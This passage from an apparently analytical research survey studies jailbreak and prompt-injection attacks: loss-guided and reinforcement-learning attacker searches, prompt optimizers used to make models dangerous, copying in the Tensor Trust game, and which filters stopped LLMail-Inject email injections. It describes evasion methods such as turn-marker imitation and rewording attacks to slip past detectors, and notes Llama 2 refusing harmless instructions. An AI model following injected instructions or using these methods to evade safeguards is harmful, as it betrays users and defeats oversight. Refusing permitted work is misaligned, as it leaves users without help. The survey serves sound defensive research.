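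$$p_{b,a}=\min\left(1,\;e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}\right),$$

where $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that depends on the request, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an additional barrier that varies randomly between versions, and $T$ is the temperature. Under this formula, small changes to a prompt produce a range of probabilities rather than a switch between 0 and 1. Biroli fitted the model to 100 versions per request, and it then predicted the results of attacks with 10,000.

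For Gemma 2 9B, $\alpha_b$ averaged 2.68. At that value, even a version of the request with no additional barrier would get an unsafe reply only $e^{-2.68}$, or about 7%, of the time. The attack therefore succeeds mostly by repeatedly trying prompts that the model nearly always refuses. The exact figure means little because Biroli set the amount of noise to keep success rates low.

These results make a universal cliff between refusal and compliance unlikely, but they don't settle the question for TAP. Biroli says the model doesn't apply to iterative attacks such as PAIR. Beyer and colleagues sampled PAIR's prompts repeatedly and found that later ones drew harmful answers somewhat more often than the first. That increase could still be an average of abrupt flips on a few requests. Settling the question would require measuring the refusal rate along individual searches.

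### Ranking failed prompts by target loss

A search can also use a score that differs between refusals. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used target loss, which requires the model's token probabilities but not its derivatives. In each round, an attacker wrote 16 prompts from the same instructions, and a program ranked them by loss. A second language model compared some of these prompts and explained what gave the better ones a lower loss. A third used the explanation to revise the instructions. Even a round in which all 16 prompts failed could therefore provide information for the next revision.

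On four target models, the lowest loss, averaged over 50 requests, fell for about ten rounds and then leveled off. On a Llama 3 model with the circuit-breaker defense, successful searches had a lower loss than failed ones at both the start and the end. Because the gap was there from the start, part of it probably reflects easier requests rather than better searching.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested directly whether the feedback pointed the right way. They calculated how likely the attacker was to write each of the 16 prompts before and after the instructions changed. If $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new instructions and $P_a$ is the prompt with the $a$-th lowest loss, the measure is

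$$\Delta_a=\log\Pr(P_a\mid S)-\log\Pr(P_a\mid S').$$

A lower $\Delta_a$ means that the new instructions favor that prompt more. Over 100 rounds, ten for each of ten requests, $\Delta_a$ generally rose with the prompt's loss, so the feedback had shifted the attacker toward the kinds of prompts that had a low loss. The two prompts with the highest loss deviated slightly from this pattern, perhaps because language models give extra weight to the end of their input.

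If the ranking matters, reversing or shuffling it should make the search succeed less often. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried both on ten requests where the original search had succeeded after more than one round. The search succeeded on five of the ten with the reversed ranking and four with the shuffled one.

The comparison with ten out of ten is not quite fair, because the experiment used only requests on which the search with the correct ranking had already succeeded. The attacker writes its prompts with some randomness, so an identical second search might have failed on some of them. If its success rate were 70%, it would still succeed on five or fewer of ten requests about 15% of the time. Repeating the search with the correct ranking would have provided the missing baseline.

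The search also kept finding attacks for longer than PAIR did. When both ran for 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, 37% of the new method's successes (about 11 requests) came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's (about two). The new method had a richer signal but also did more work, with up to 240 replies and 1,920 loss calculations per request.

Using the loss helped most when the attacker was weak. With Vicuna as the attacker and Llama 3 8B as the target, Sabbaghi and colleagues' method succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 18% for a version of TAP. With the stronger Mixtral as the attacker, their method succeeded on 88% and TAP on 76%. A capable attacker may be able to extract from the text of a refusal some of the information that a weaker one can get only from the loss.

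These experiments support the idea that failed prompts can differ in ways that their identical scores of 1 don't show. They don't show that loss measures the distance to the boundary, and loss was also an unreliable guide in suffix searches. On the model with circuit breakers, it stayed high even though attacks succeeded on 44% of requests. Some of the replies began with a refusal and then complied, and a loss based on an agreeable opening can't detect that compliance.

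### General prompt optimizers as attackers

Developers use automatic optimizers to improve the instructions they give a model for ordinary tasks. One of these, GEPA, works much like TAP. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes how GEPA gives a language model the current instructions and a batch of tasks, responses and rewards, then asks it for better instructions.

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used GEPA and two other optimizers to raise a danger score, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each response on a scale from 0 to 1. The optimizers edited only the system prompt, not the harmful requests. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who controls the developer's instructions, as anyone building an application on a model does, rather than an ordinary chatbot user. The table shows the average danger scores.

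| Target | No optimizer | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimizer raised the score on every model, and SIMBA raised it most. Shamsi and colleagues write that GEPA came second throughout, but in their figures MIPROv2 beat it on Llama and Qwen. The scores without an optimizer aren't a neutral baseline, because the starting system prompt already told the models to answer.

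An average can't show whether individual responses changed abruptly. Claude's average of 0.347 could mean that about a third of its responses were fully dangerous or that nearly all were borderline.

Averaging does help the search, however. Suppose one system prompt has to work on 50 requests, and each response is either a refusal or full compliance. The average score then rises by two points out of 100 each time another request flips to compliance. An optimizer can follow that gradual rise, even though the score for each request changes in a single jump. But if the model refuses all 50, the average is zero and the optimizer has no rise to follow.

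### Training an attacker when every attempt fails

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) cite this lack of signal as their motivation in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which changes its weights so that it writes more of the prompts that earn high rewards. The requests concerned chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 100.

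The training compares each prompt with others from the same batch. In simplified form, a prompt with score $s_i$ receives the learning signal

$$A_i=s_i-\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the batch average. If the target refuses everything, every score is zero and so is every signal. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 would earn any reward. A batch of 64 would then contain such a prompt only about 0.6% of the time, and the attacker would learn nothing from the other batches. A 100-point scale is no help if every response scores zero.

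Burzyński and colleagues changed the target instead of the scale. They trained a version of the target that rarely refused, then restored its refusals in stages. The attacker moved to a harder version once it was scoring well, and ended with the original model. Unlike in self-play, where the target also trains, only the attacker learned during this process.

They compared the curriculum with two alternatives. The first trains directly against the original model. The second, called the propensity bound or PRBO, samples responses from a weakened model and adjusts the reward according to how likely the original model would be to produce them.

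In the first experiment, each attacker learned to elicit one kind of response. Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which thousands of untrained attempts had failed. They tested 12 combinations of request and target, using Google's Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Direct training and PRBO each averaged a success rate above 1% in only one combination. The curriculum had the highest average in all 12, but its averages ranged from almost zero to 61%.

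A further test supports the explanation that the attacker needs a continuous signal. When the steps between versions were too large, all three attackers reached the original model and then failed against it.

In the second experiment, each attacker trained on eight kinds of response and then tried to elicit 39 others. The table gives the average success rate on those 39.

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
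|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

PRBO did best here, and direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b. The attacker may have learned enough from succeeding on easier requests to begin succeeding on harder ones, making the mixture of requests a curriculum in itself.

Some early failures came from the attacker rather than the target. In the single-request experiments, attackers trained with PRBO often kept refusing to write attacks. In one setting, Burzyński and colleagues removed most of those refusals before training, but only one of three attackers succeeded, so the refusals were not the only problem. Still, failures in a search record can partly reflect the attacker's own safety training, and attempts in which the attacker refused are not evidence that the target's safeguards worked.

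During one run against Gemma, the successful prompts changed from openly adversarial scenarios to academic and educational ones as Gemma began refusing again. Separately trained attackers arrived at similar framings. This suggests that refusal depends partly on the apparent purpose of a request, although Burzyński and colleagues inferred this from reading examples, not from varying the purpose while keeping everything else fixed.

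The success rates also depend on the judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was itself one of the targets. Other models used as judges agreed with it, and with one another, 78–90% of the time, but they tended to give gpt-oss-120b's responses lower scores.

### What different feedback lets a searcher learn

The searches described so far differ in how much they can learn from a failed prompt:

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it can miss |
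|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Which token changes are likely to make a chosen opening more probable | Whether a real token swap has the predicted effect, and whether the model will go on to comply |
| Target loss | Which of several failed prompts makes the opening most probable | Compliance that begins in other words |
| Judge's score | How fully a response meets the request | Differences between refusals |
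| Yes or no | Whether a prompt worked | Which failure came closest |

Gradients are by far the most informative of these. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one gradient calculation estimates the effect of 640,000 possible token swaps. But gradients and loss describe only the chosen opening of the response. A judge evaluates the response itself, although its scores reveal almost nothing until the model begins to comply.

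The number of grades on the judge's scale matters less than how often the judge uses each one. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. But if 1% of prompts score 10 and the rest score 1, both carry only 0.08 bits per prompt. This may be why TAP did just as well with a yes-or-no judge.

Sparse feedback can slow a search without stopping it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that yes-or-no feedback was enough to defeat classifiers that companies had deployed, though the search set off many flags that monitoring across queries could catch.

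## Tensor Trust: how people edit, copy and repair

An automated search builds each new prompt from its own earlier attempts. A person can also borrow a prompt from somebody else, and attack logs don't usually show when that happens. The records of Tensor Trust, an online game, give some indication because they contain every attack each player sent or received from June 2023 to February 2024.

### How the game works

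In Tensor Trust, a language model guards each player's virtual bank account. The player writes a defense in three parts: an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The defense should make the model reply "access granted" to the code and reject anything else. An attacker, who can't see the defense, submits text that the game places between the two instructions before sending everything to the model. If the reply is exactly "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. If not, the defender earns a small reward.

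Tensor Trust involves prompt injection, so a flip here is a change from following the defender's instructions to following the attacker's. The fixed winning phrase avoids most of the judging errors that affect jailbreak records, but it creates near-misses. If a model grants access and then adds a friendly question, the response counts as a failed attack under the rules.

Players attacked in two ways. Hijacking makes the model grant access directly, while extraction makes it reveal the access code, which the attacker then enters. In an extraction attack, the game scores the prompt that extracted the code as a failure and the code itself as a success. Anyone who compares only the last failed prompt with the first successful one will therefore credit the code instead of the prompt that extracted it.

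Toyer and colleagues launched the game to find such attacks systematically, instead of waiting for users to discover and share them. Their first release had 126,808 attacks, and the enlarged release has over 563,000, along with 118,000 defenses.

Some edits in a player's sequence of attempts have nothing to do with the model. Players attacking a lower-ranked account had to obey a restriction, such as writing without vowels. The model's output also varied slightly even at temperature zero, so players sometimes had to enter a correct code more than once.

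### Waves of strategies

Toyer and colleagues used an algorithm to group 3,912 distinct successful attacks by shared tokens, and ended up with 16 strategies. The most common were asking or ordering the model directly (374 attacks), opening with a long block of repeated characters (304) and dictating how the reply should begin (221).

Successful attacks often combined two parts. One made the model disregard the opening instruction, for example by presenting it as finished, mistaken or unrelated. The other made the model produce particular words. This suggests that the model couldn't reliably distinguish the defender's text from the attacker's. Labeling the messages by source didn't help much. In a test on 100 samples, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted between 19% and 31% of hijacks, no matter which parts of the prompt were labeled as trusted instructions.

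Over nine weeks, the popular strategies shifted from direct requests to one particular role-play, and then to a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't repeat correctly. Toyer and colleagues attribute these shifts to copying. The game showed players the full text and result of every attack on their account, and players took useful parts from the attacks that had beaten them. The designers shared this information so that players could repair their defenses, and they expected players to reuse the attacks too.

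The waves alone don't prove that players learned from one another, though. People had already described the rare token and the effect of repeated characters on public websites, so many players could have read the same post. Jailbreak prompts spread this way outside the game as well. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that they usually appeared first on Reddit and Discord and reached other websites 23 days later on average. Players also didn't write all the text in the game themselves. One player told Toyer and colleagues that GPT-4 had produced most of the story in a successful role-play attack.

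The strategy counts cover only attacks that worked, so they don't measure success rates either. A strategy may be common simply because many players tried it. For hijacking, Toyer and colleagues also dropped any text that players had used against only one account, which favors reused texts.

### What players copied

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested the copying explanation on all 563,349 attack records. About 416,000 of these were attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defenses or in a practice area. The records contain 271,378 distinct texts, not counting differences in capitalization and spacing.

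Because players often edit an attack before using it, Chen and colleagues also grouped the texts into families of variants. They broke each text into overlapping sequences of five characters and measured similarity as

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two texts. A text joined a family if its similarity to the family's first member was at least 0.6. This produced 121,226 families.

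That threshold is strict for short texts. A 40-character text has at most 36 sequences, and changing one letter in the middle replaces five of them, which gives a similarity of 31/41, or 0.76. Changing two letters far apart lowers it to 26/46, or 0.57, and the edited text starts a new family. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions read 130 pairs from within families and judged all of them to be edited copies. But the assistant judged all 30 pairs that had narrowly missed the threshold the same way, so the families leave out some edited copies.

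To measure copying, Chen and colleagues looked at 245,829 cases where a player received a particular text for the first time. For each, they chose up to five comparison texts that other players had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. The player had never used these texts and did not receive them in the following two weeks. The table shows how often players sent each kind of text to somebody else within a week.

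| Result when the player received the text | Number | Reused within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the defense | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| Revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| Failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| Comparison text, not received | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

A player's general level of activity can't explain the gap between 10.0% and 0.03%, because the same player had the same week to use either text. The difference was between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments. Receiving a failed attack mattered much less. Players reused failed attacks more often than comparison texts, but the difference reversed once Chen and colleagues accounted for each text's identity and popularity.

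Targets might also have picked up the text in a chat group they shared with the attacker. If so, they should have used the attacker's other recent texts too. Targets used those no more often than the comparison texts, so a shared group probably doesn't explain most of the reuse. Attackers could still have shared one text selectively, or both players could have seen it outside the game.

Players seem to have chosen which attacks to reuse by whether they had succeeded, not by how the model's reply read. In a sample of near-misses, the research assistant judged that 98% of the replies granted access at least partly, yet players reused near-misses about as rarely as failures. After adjustment for the text, the defense and the sender, players were 7.3 points more likely to reuse a success than a failure, while the difference between near-misses and failures was −0.5 points (95% interval −1.6 to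 0.7).

Players may still have got ideas from near-misses. They were 2.2 percentage points more likely to use a different text from the same family after receiving a near-miss than after receiving a failure, and the increase after a success was only slightly larger, at 2.6 points. But in 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke the defense within an hour, nearly always with another text, so some players may have copied the later version that worked. When Chen and colleagues counted only new variants that the player was the first to use, the increase after a near-miss was 1.0 point, which could be chance.

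### How much of the record is copied

Chen and colleagues also traced where the text of each attack could have come from. The table covers 300,092 attacks on other players and excludes very short texts and those that contained the access code.

| Possible source of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
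| Player had received a related text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Player was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Most attempts were original, but attempts that copied a text the player had already received succeeded four times as often as original ones. Players mainly copied texts that had already worked, whereas many original texts were drafts that failed, so the difference doesn't show that copying made anyone a better attacker.

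The 23.2% is a share of successful hijacks, not of texts or people, and players used each received text about seven times on average. The percentage is based on players receiving a text before using it, so they could have copied it but may have found it elsewhere.

Copying was concentrated among the players who were already attacking most. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, a successful attack was 17.4 percentage points more likely than a failed one to lead to reuse, compared with 0.4 points among players who had made none. Only six of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received. The longest sequences of attempts are therefore the most likely to contain other people's work, even though they look most useful for studying how a person searches.

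### Popularity and weakness

In a partly copied record, the popularity of an edit depends on how many people saw it as well as on how well it works. Three of the texts that Chen and colleagues list make this clear, because the same number of recipients reused each one:

| Kind of text | Players who received it | Broke their defense | Players who reused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 302 | 61% | 38 |
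| Repeated characters, first version | 208 | 73% | 38 |
| Repeated characters, second version | 131 | 79% | 38 |

More than twice as many players used the role-play as used the second repeated-character text, but the role-play worked less often. The number of players who used a text therefore doesn't show how well it worked. The success rates don't rank the three texts fairly either, because the texts faced different defenses.

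An experiment with music shows how much popularity can differ from quality. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered unknown songs to 14,341 people. Some chose independently. Others were split into eight groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The groups that saw these counts had bigger hits, and the hits differed from group to group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

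An attack's popularity should depend more on its quality than a song's does, because players can see whether an attack worked. A very popular attack therefore probably works against some defenses, but its lead over the next most popular one may still be an accident of who received it first.

Copying can also narrow a search. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 47,967 contest entries whose code and scores became public, so other contestants could build on them. Half of the entries had a similarity above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the current leader, and the code became less varied as each contest went on. Entries that differed sharply from the leader usually did worse, but a few brought the largest gains. If attackers crowd around one strategy in the same way, we can't conclude that a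 safeguard would resist other kinds of attack just because they are missing from the log. The crowding was probably milder in Tensor Trust because players saw only the attacks on their own accounts.

One persistent person can leave much the same record as many people copying each other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The successful attempts included five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. A single participant wrote all 63, though they might look like the work of many people converging on one weakness. Three of the other four groups also had one author each.

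Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but they left repeated strategies in the data because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them.

A fairer test of weakness would take one text from each family, regardless of popularity, and run it several times against the same set of defenses. That would separate how well an attack works from how far it spread. It would still miss weaknesses that no player thought to look for.

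### Repairs that move the boundary

Players changed their defenses too. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, counting the first time each family of attacks hijacked a given account. The account's owner returned within a week after only 27% of them. When owners returned, they changed their defense 78% of the time, usually by rewriting the instructions. In 45% of cases, they used the same family of attack against somebody else.

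An attack might work less well after a repair because the repair helped, or because players everywhere were learning to stop it. To separate these, Chen and colleagues compared the change in the attack's success rate, $s$, against the repaired account with the change against other accounts over the same period:

$$D=\left(s_{\text{repaired}}^{\text{after}}-s_{\text{repaired}}^{\text{before}}\right)-\left(s_{\text{others}}^{\text{after}}-s_{\text{others}}^{\text{before}}\right).$$

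Only 203 breaches had enough later attacks for this comparison. Across them, $D$ was −24.5 percentage points (95% interval −36.2 to −13.3). In a slightly larger group of 218 breaches, attacks from the same family succeeded 54% of the time before the repair and 24% after. Their success rate against other accounts changed little, from 30% to 28%.

The estimated benefit was largest, at 47.4 points, for the exact text that had broken the defense. It fell to 37.8 points for close variants and to 16.5 points under the loosest definition of a family. This trend suggests that players did more to block the attack they had seen and others close to it than to fix the underlying weakness, but it isn't conclusive because the estimates come from different sets of breaches.

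The size of the effect is also uncertain because attackers chose whether to return and because five heavily used families account for 45% of the weight in the main estimate.

Repairs make an attacker's trajectory harder to interpret. If a text works one day and an edited version fails the next, the owner may have rewritten the defense overnight, or the attacker may have moved on to a different account. Two attempts are a fair test of an edit only if they faced the same defense. The records include the defense that each attack faced, so readers can check this.

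### Old models and homemade defenses

GPT-3.5 Turbo guarded the account in 78% of the attacks on other players, and two other models from 2023, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, guarded nearly all the rest. Later models resist these attacks much better. On a test that Toyer and colleagues built from the game, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 18.4% of hijacks and GPT-4 resisted 84.3%. Part of that gap comes from how they selected the attacks, since they kept only those that beat at least two of the three models used in the game.

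In OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 Mini scored 0.86 against Tensor Trust attacks when the defense had top-level authority and 0.76 when it had developer-level authority. Extra training in ranking instructions by source raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.91. But these were old attacks written against other models, and players who could see GPT-5 Mini's replies and adapt to them might do considerably better.

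Each successful attack in the game also depended on the defense a player had written. A success may therefore reflect a careless instruction as much as a weakness in the model, so the overall success rate of 7.9% doesn't measure any model's security.

The game also did not involve refusing harmful content. Refusals could make a model look more resistant to attack, because a model that refuses to play the guard won't let an attacker in. Llama 2 7B resisted 66.1% of hijacks but accepted the correct access code only 19.1% of the time, partly because it refused harmless instructions as unsafe.

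Toyer and colleagues also tested three of the attacks on trained refusals, adapting them to request a joke about a head of state, which chatbots of the time usually declined to tell. One attack worked reliably on three chatbots across ten wordings of the request. The other two did no better than a passage of irrelevant text, so success at overriding a player's instructions is weak evidence that an attack will also overcome safety training.

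## LLMail-Inject: which safeguard stopped each attempt

Most applications have more than one safeguard, so knowing that an attack failed, as we do in Tensor Trust, doesn't tell us which safeguard stopped it. LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft ran with researchers from two European institutes, recorded which safeguard stopped each failed attempt. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get an email assistant to send a message that its user had not asked for (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

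### The contest

The attacker sent an email to an imaginary user. The user then asked the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent messages, and a program collected emails for the assistant to read. The attacker won if the assistant used its email-sending tool with the right address and content.

The challenge had four retrieval levels, which differed in how many emails the assistant read, where the attacker's email came among them, whether the assistant read that email automatically, and whether the attacker had to extract data from the inbox (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). When retrieval wasn't automatic, the attacker's email also had to look relevant to the user's question, which gave the attacker less freedom in how to write it.

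At each retrieval level, attackers faced five defenses:

| Defense | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A classifier reads the text and flags likely injections |
| TaskTracker | A classifier reads the model's activations and flags signs that an email has changed the task |
| LLM judge | A language model reads the text and decides whether it is an attack |
| Spotlighting | The program marks email text as outside material, so that the assistant can tell it from instructions |
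| Combination | All four together |

LLMail-Inject also had two target models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Four retrieval levels, five defenses and two models make 40 puzzles, and the two highest-scoring teams each solved 36.

Attackers knew which defense they faced but couldn't see the assistant's replies. Instead, they got a yes or no for each objective: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email escaped detection, whether the assistant called the tool, and whether the address and content were correct.

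### Where the attempts failed

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, sorted all the attempts by the stage they reached:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Not retrieved | 1.84% |
| Retrieved but detected | 49.66% |
| Undetected, but no tool call | 46.80% |
| Undetected tool call, wrong address | 0.27% |
| Undetected tool call, wrong content | 0.71% |
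| Full success | 0.72% |

Very few attempts failed at retrieval. Nearly all the rest failed because a filter caught the email or the assistant ignored it. Of the 1.70% that got past both, about 42% succeeded completely.

The feedback on each stage also made failures more useful to the attacker. If attackers had learned only whether an attempt succeeded, each result would have carried about 0.06 bits on average. With the six outcomes in the table, each result carried about 1.2 bits on average, some twenty times as much. Real attackers might not get such detailed feedback, though they could often test an attack on their own accounts and read the replies.

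The table counts every detected email as stopped by the filter, even if the assistant would have ignored that email anyway. The contest recorded tool calls for detected emails too. In the first phase, filters detected about 183,000 emails, of which about 34,000 triggered the tool. The other 149,000 would have failed without the filter, so it made a difference for at most 19% of the emails it caught.

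### Wording that moves the model and alerts the filter

Undetected emails triggered the tool much less often than detected ones. In the first phase, about 180,000 retrieved emails escaped detection, and 7,200 of them (4.0%) led to a tool call, compared with 18.6% of the detected ones.

If detection had no relation to the email's effect on the assistant, the undetected emails would have produced their proportional share of the roughly 41,200 tool calls:

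$$41{,}200\times\frac{180{,}000}{363{,}000}\approx 20{,}400.$$

They produced about a third of that. An attacker needs an email that gets past both the model and the filter, and such emails were much rarer than you would expect from the two separate rates.

Part of the gap could come from the mix of attempts. Spotlighting doesn't flag emails, so attempts against it alone presumably count as undetected. It may also have made the assistant harder to influence. But even if those attempts were a fifth of the total and none of them triggered the tool, the rate for the remaining undetected emails would be only about 7%. Drafts and tests are harder to rule out as an explanation. A half-written email with no real instruction would neither set off a filter nor influence the assistant, and contestants probably sent many of these.

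A better test takes attacks that already work and changes only how suspicious they look. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) had a language model rewrite genuine injections as innocuous prose. Detectors missed nearly all of the rewritten attacks, but their success rate against the target models fell from 38.5% to between 15% and 20%. This is good evidence that some of the wording that influences a model also helps detectors spot the attack.

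Some attacks still get through, however, so the two boundaries must overlap only partly. A model follows an email if it treats the text as a reason to act. The filters that Biswas tested responded mostly to harmful-sounding content, and much less to whether a document contained a planted instruction. They gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so a slightly stricter threshold would catch few of them.

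Filters that react to vocabulary also flag harmless text. Hashmi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the contest emails and a second collection of injections, then tested it on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. It flagged 65.2% of them. Adding similar harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 0.6%. Some models similarly refuse safe questions because they contain an alarming word.

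Some attacks contain nothing for a text filter to recognize. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that somebody had already authorized the assistant to act or made an ordinary request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance.

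That result is unsurprising, because the claim of authorization could be true and a filter that receives only the email cannot check it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any fixed rule strict enough to stop every false claim will also block some true ones.

### How much work each defense caused

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report that text classifiers flagged 60–68% of attacks (their recall) and the LLM judge flagged 99.4%. The classifiers therefore missed 32–40% of attacks, more than fifty times the judge's 0.6%.

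The difference in effort was much smaller. Teams typically made about 506 attempts before their first success against the judge, between five and six times the 89 they made against a text classifier. Once a flag shows attackers that the judge has caught an email, they change their approach, and their later emails are harder to catch than the average one. Attackers also had to make the assistant act, and one who got past a classifier quickly might still spend dozens of attempts trying to do so.

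The ratio is also biased because it counts attempts before the first success, which leaves out teams that never succeeded. If more teams gave up on the judge, the real difference in difficulty is larger than it looks. Teams could also have practiced on easier puzzles before attempting the judge, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Combining the defenses raised recall to 99.8%. That cuts the judge's misses by about two-thirds, but a single classifier could have done as much if its errors had nothing to do with the judge's. With 60% recall, it would catch 60% of what the judge missed and leave

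$$0.006\times(1-0.60)=0.0024,$$

or 0.24% of all attacks. The combination included two other detectors, so the emails that escaped the judge were probably harder than average for them as well. The rounding in these figures leaves some doubt about how large the overlap was.

Counted by team rather than by attempt, the success rate against the combination was still 16.6%. If a filter misses one email in 500 and each email has an independent chance of being missed, someone who sends 500 emails will get at least one past it 63% of the time. The assistant must still follow the email's instructions for the attack to succeed, but a recall figure needs to be read alongside an estimate of how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

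A judge also takes more compute to run than a small classifier. Because the judge is a language model, an attacker can try to influence its verdict with instructions in the email.

### How the teams edited

The winner, who competed alone, told Microsoft that building a prompt in small steps worked better than starting with a long, complex one. Small steps suit the contest's feedback because when a short addition changes one of the flags, the attacker has a good idea of what caused it, whereas a complete rewrite could change several flags for several reasons.

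Tsun-Han Chiang, another leading contestant, describes first imitating the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, which made the assistant more likely to comply. The judge recognized this, so Chiang switched to less conspicuous formatting and also tried other languages and random character changes. The separate flags show that the original wording worked on the model but the judge caught it, whereas the final result alone would record only a failure.

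A third team adapted its attacks to how each of the two target models distributed its attention. None of these accounts includes a controlled comparison, and all come from people near the top of the leaderboard, so they provide little evidence of what the many unsuccessful teams tried.

The records include the team and time of each attempt, so anyone can put a team's emails in order. But an email isn't necessarily a revision of the one before it, because teammates could be attacking different puzzles or sending emails before earlier results came back.

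Repeated texts offer a clearer comparison where a team sent the same email to puzzles with different defenses. The 461,640 attempts contain 208,095 distinct submissions, so teams used each text a little more than twice on average. If a repeated email triggers the tool every time but only the judge detects it, the filters explain the different outcomes.

### After the blocklist

For a second phase, which began in March 2025, the organizers blocked the attacks that had succeeded in the first, including paraphrases of them. Hashmi and colleagues give the results for each phase:

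| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Not detected | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| Tool called, detected or not | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| Full success | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The share of attempts that succeeded fell by more than half, but the share that went undetected barely changed. Attackers evidently found new wording that escaped the stronger filters but had less effect on the assistant.

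Subtracting the first phase from the combined totals leaves roughly 650 tool calls triggered by undetected emails in the second phase, or about 0.7% of attempts, down from 1.9% in the first. In both phases, a little under half of the undetected emails that triggered the tool succeeded completely. Nearly all of the decline in complete successes therefore came from having fewer emails that could both escape the filter and influence the model. Detected emails still triggered the tool more often than undetected ones in the second phase, at about 11% compared with between 1% and 2%.

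The drop in tool calls can't be attributed to the blocklist alone, because any of several other changes could have contributed. According to Microsoft, the organizers also cleaned the incoming text, updated the judge and both classifiers, and changed the assistant's instructions and the user's request to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails. They reused only two of the four retrieval levels, and different people may have taken part.

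*SoK* explains that the organizers sorted attacks into direct instructions, which address the assistant openly; obfuscation, which disguises the text; and social engineering, which resembles ordinary mail asking the reader for something. A blocklist of paraphrases should work best against direct instructions, because there are a limited number of plain ways to ask for the same message. Social engineering allows more variation, because the same request can fit into many believable business situations.

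Hashmi and colleagues found some sign of a move in that direction. They trained a classifier on the first phase to predict which emails would succeed, then examined a sample of its errors on the second phase. In 44% of the sampled errors, the classifier had missed attacks that manipulated conversation boundaries, especially ones resembling routine meeting confirmations. Because the sample includes only the classifier's errors, it can't show how common the approach became across all emails.

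The same experiment gives better evidence that what escaped the filter changed more between phases than what influenced the assistant. With a random split of the data, a classifier could rank emails by their chance of escaping detection with a score of 0.906, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.455 when trained on the first phase and tested on the second. Emails that resembled earlier escapes were now slightly more likely than others to be caught, as would tend to happen with a blocklist of old successes. Predictions of which undetected emails would trigger the tool held up better, at 0.704.

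Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the last stages, the choice of address and content, are easier to predict than the earlier ones. Their main measure, the F1 score, is higher for those stages, but it also rises when the outcome is common. The ranking scores for the last stages were only 0.625 and 0.668, below the 0.704 for tool calls. A simpler reason to check addresses and content is that a program can compare them directly with what the user requested.

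### Replaying the emails on newer models

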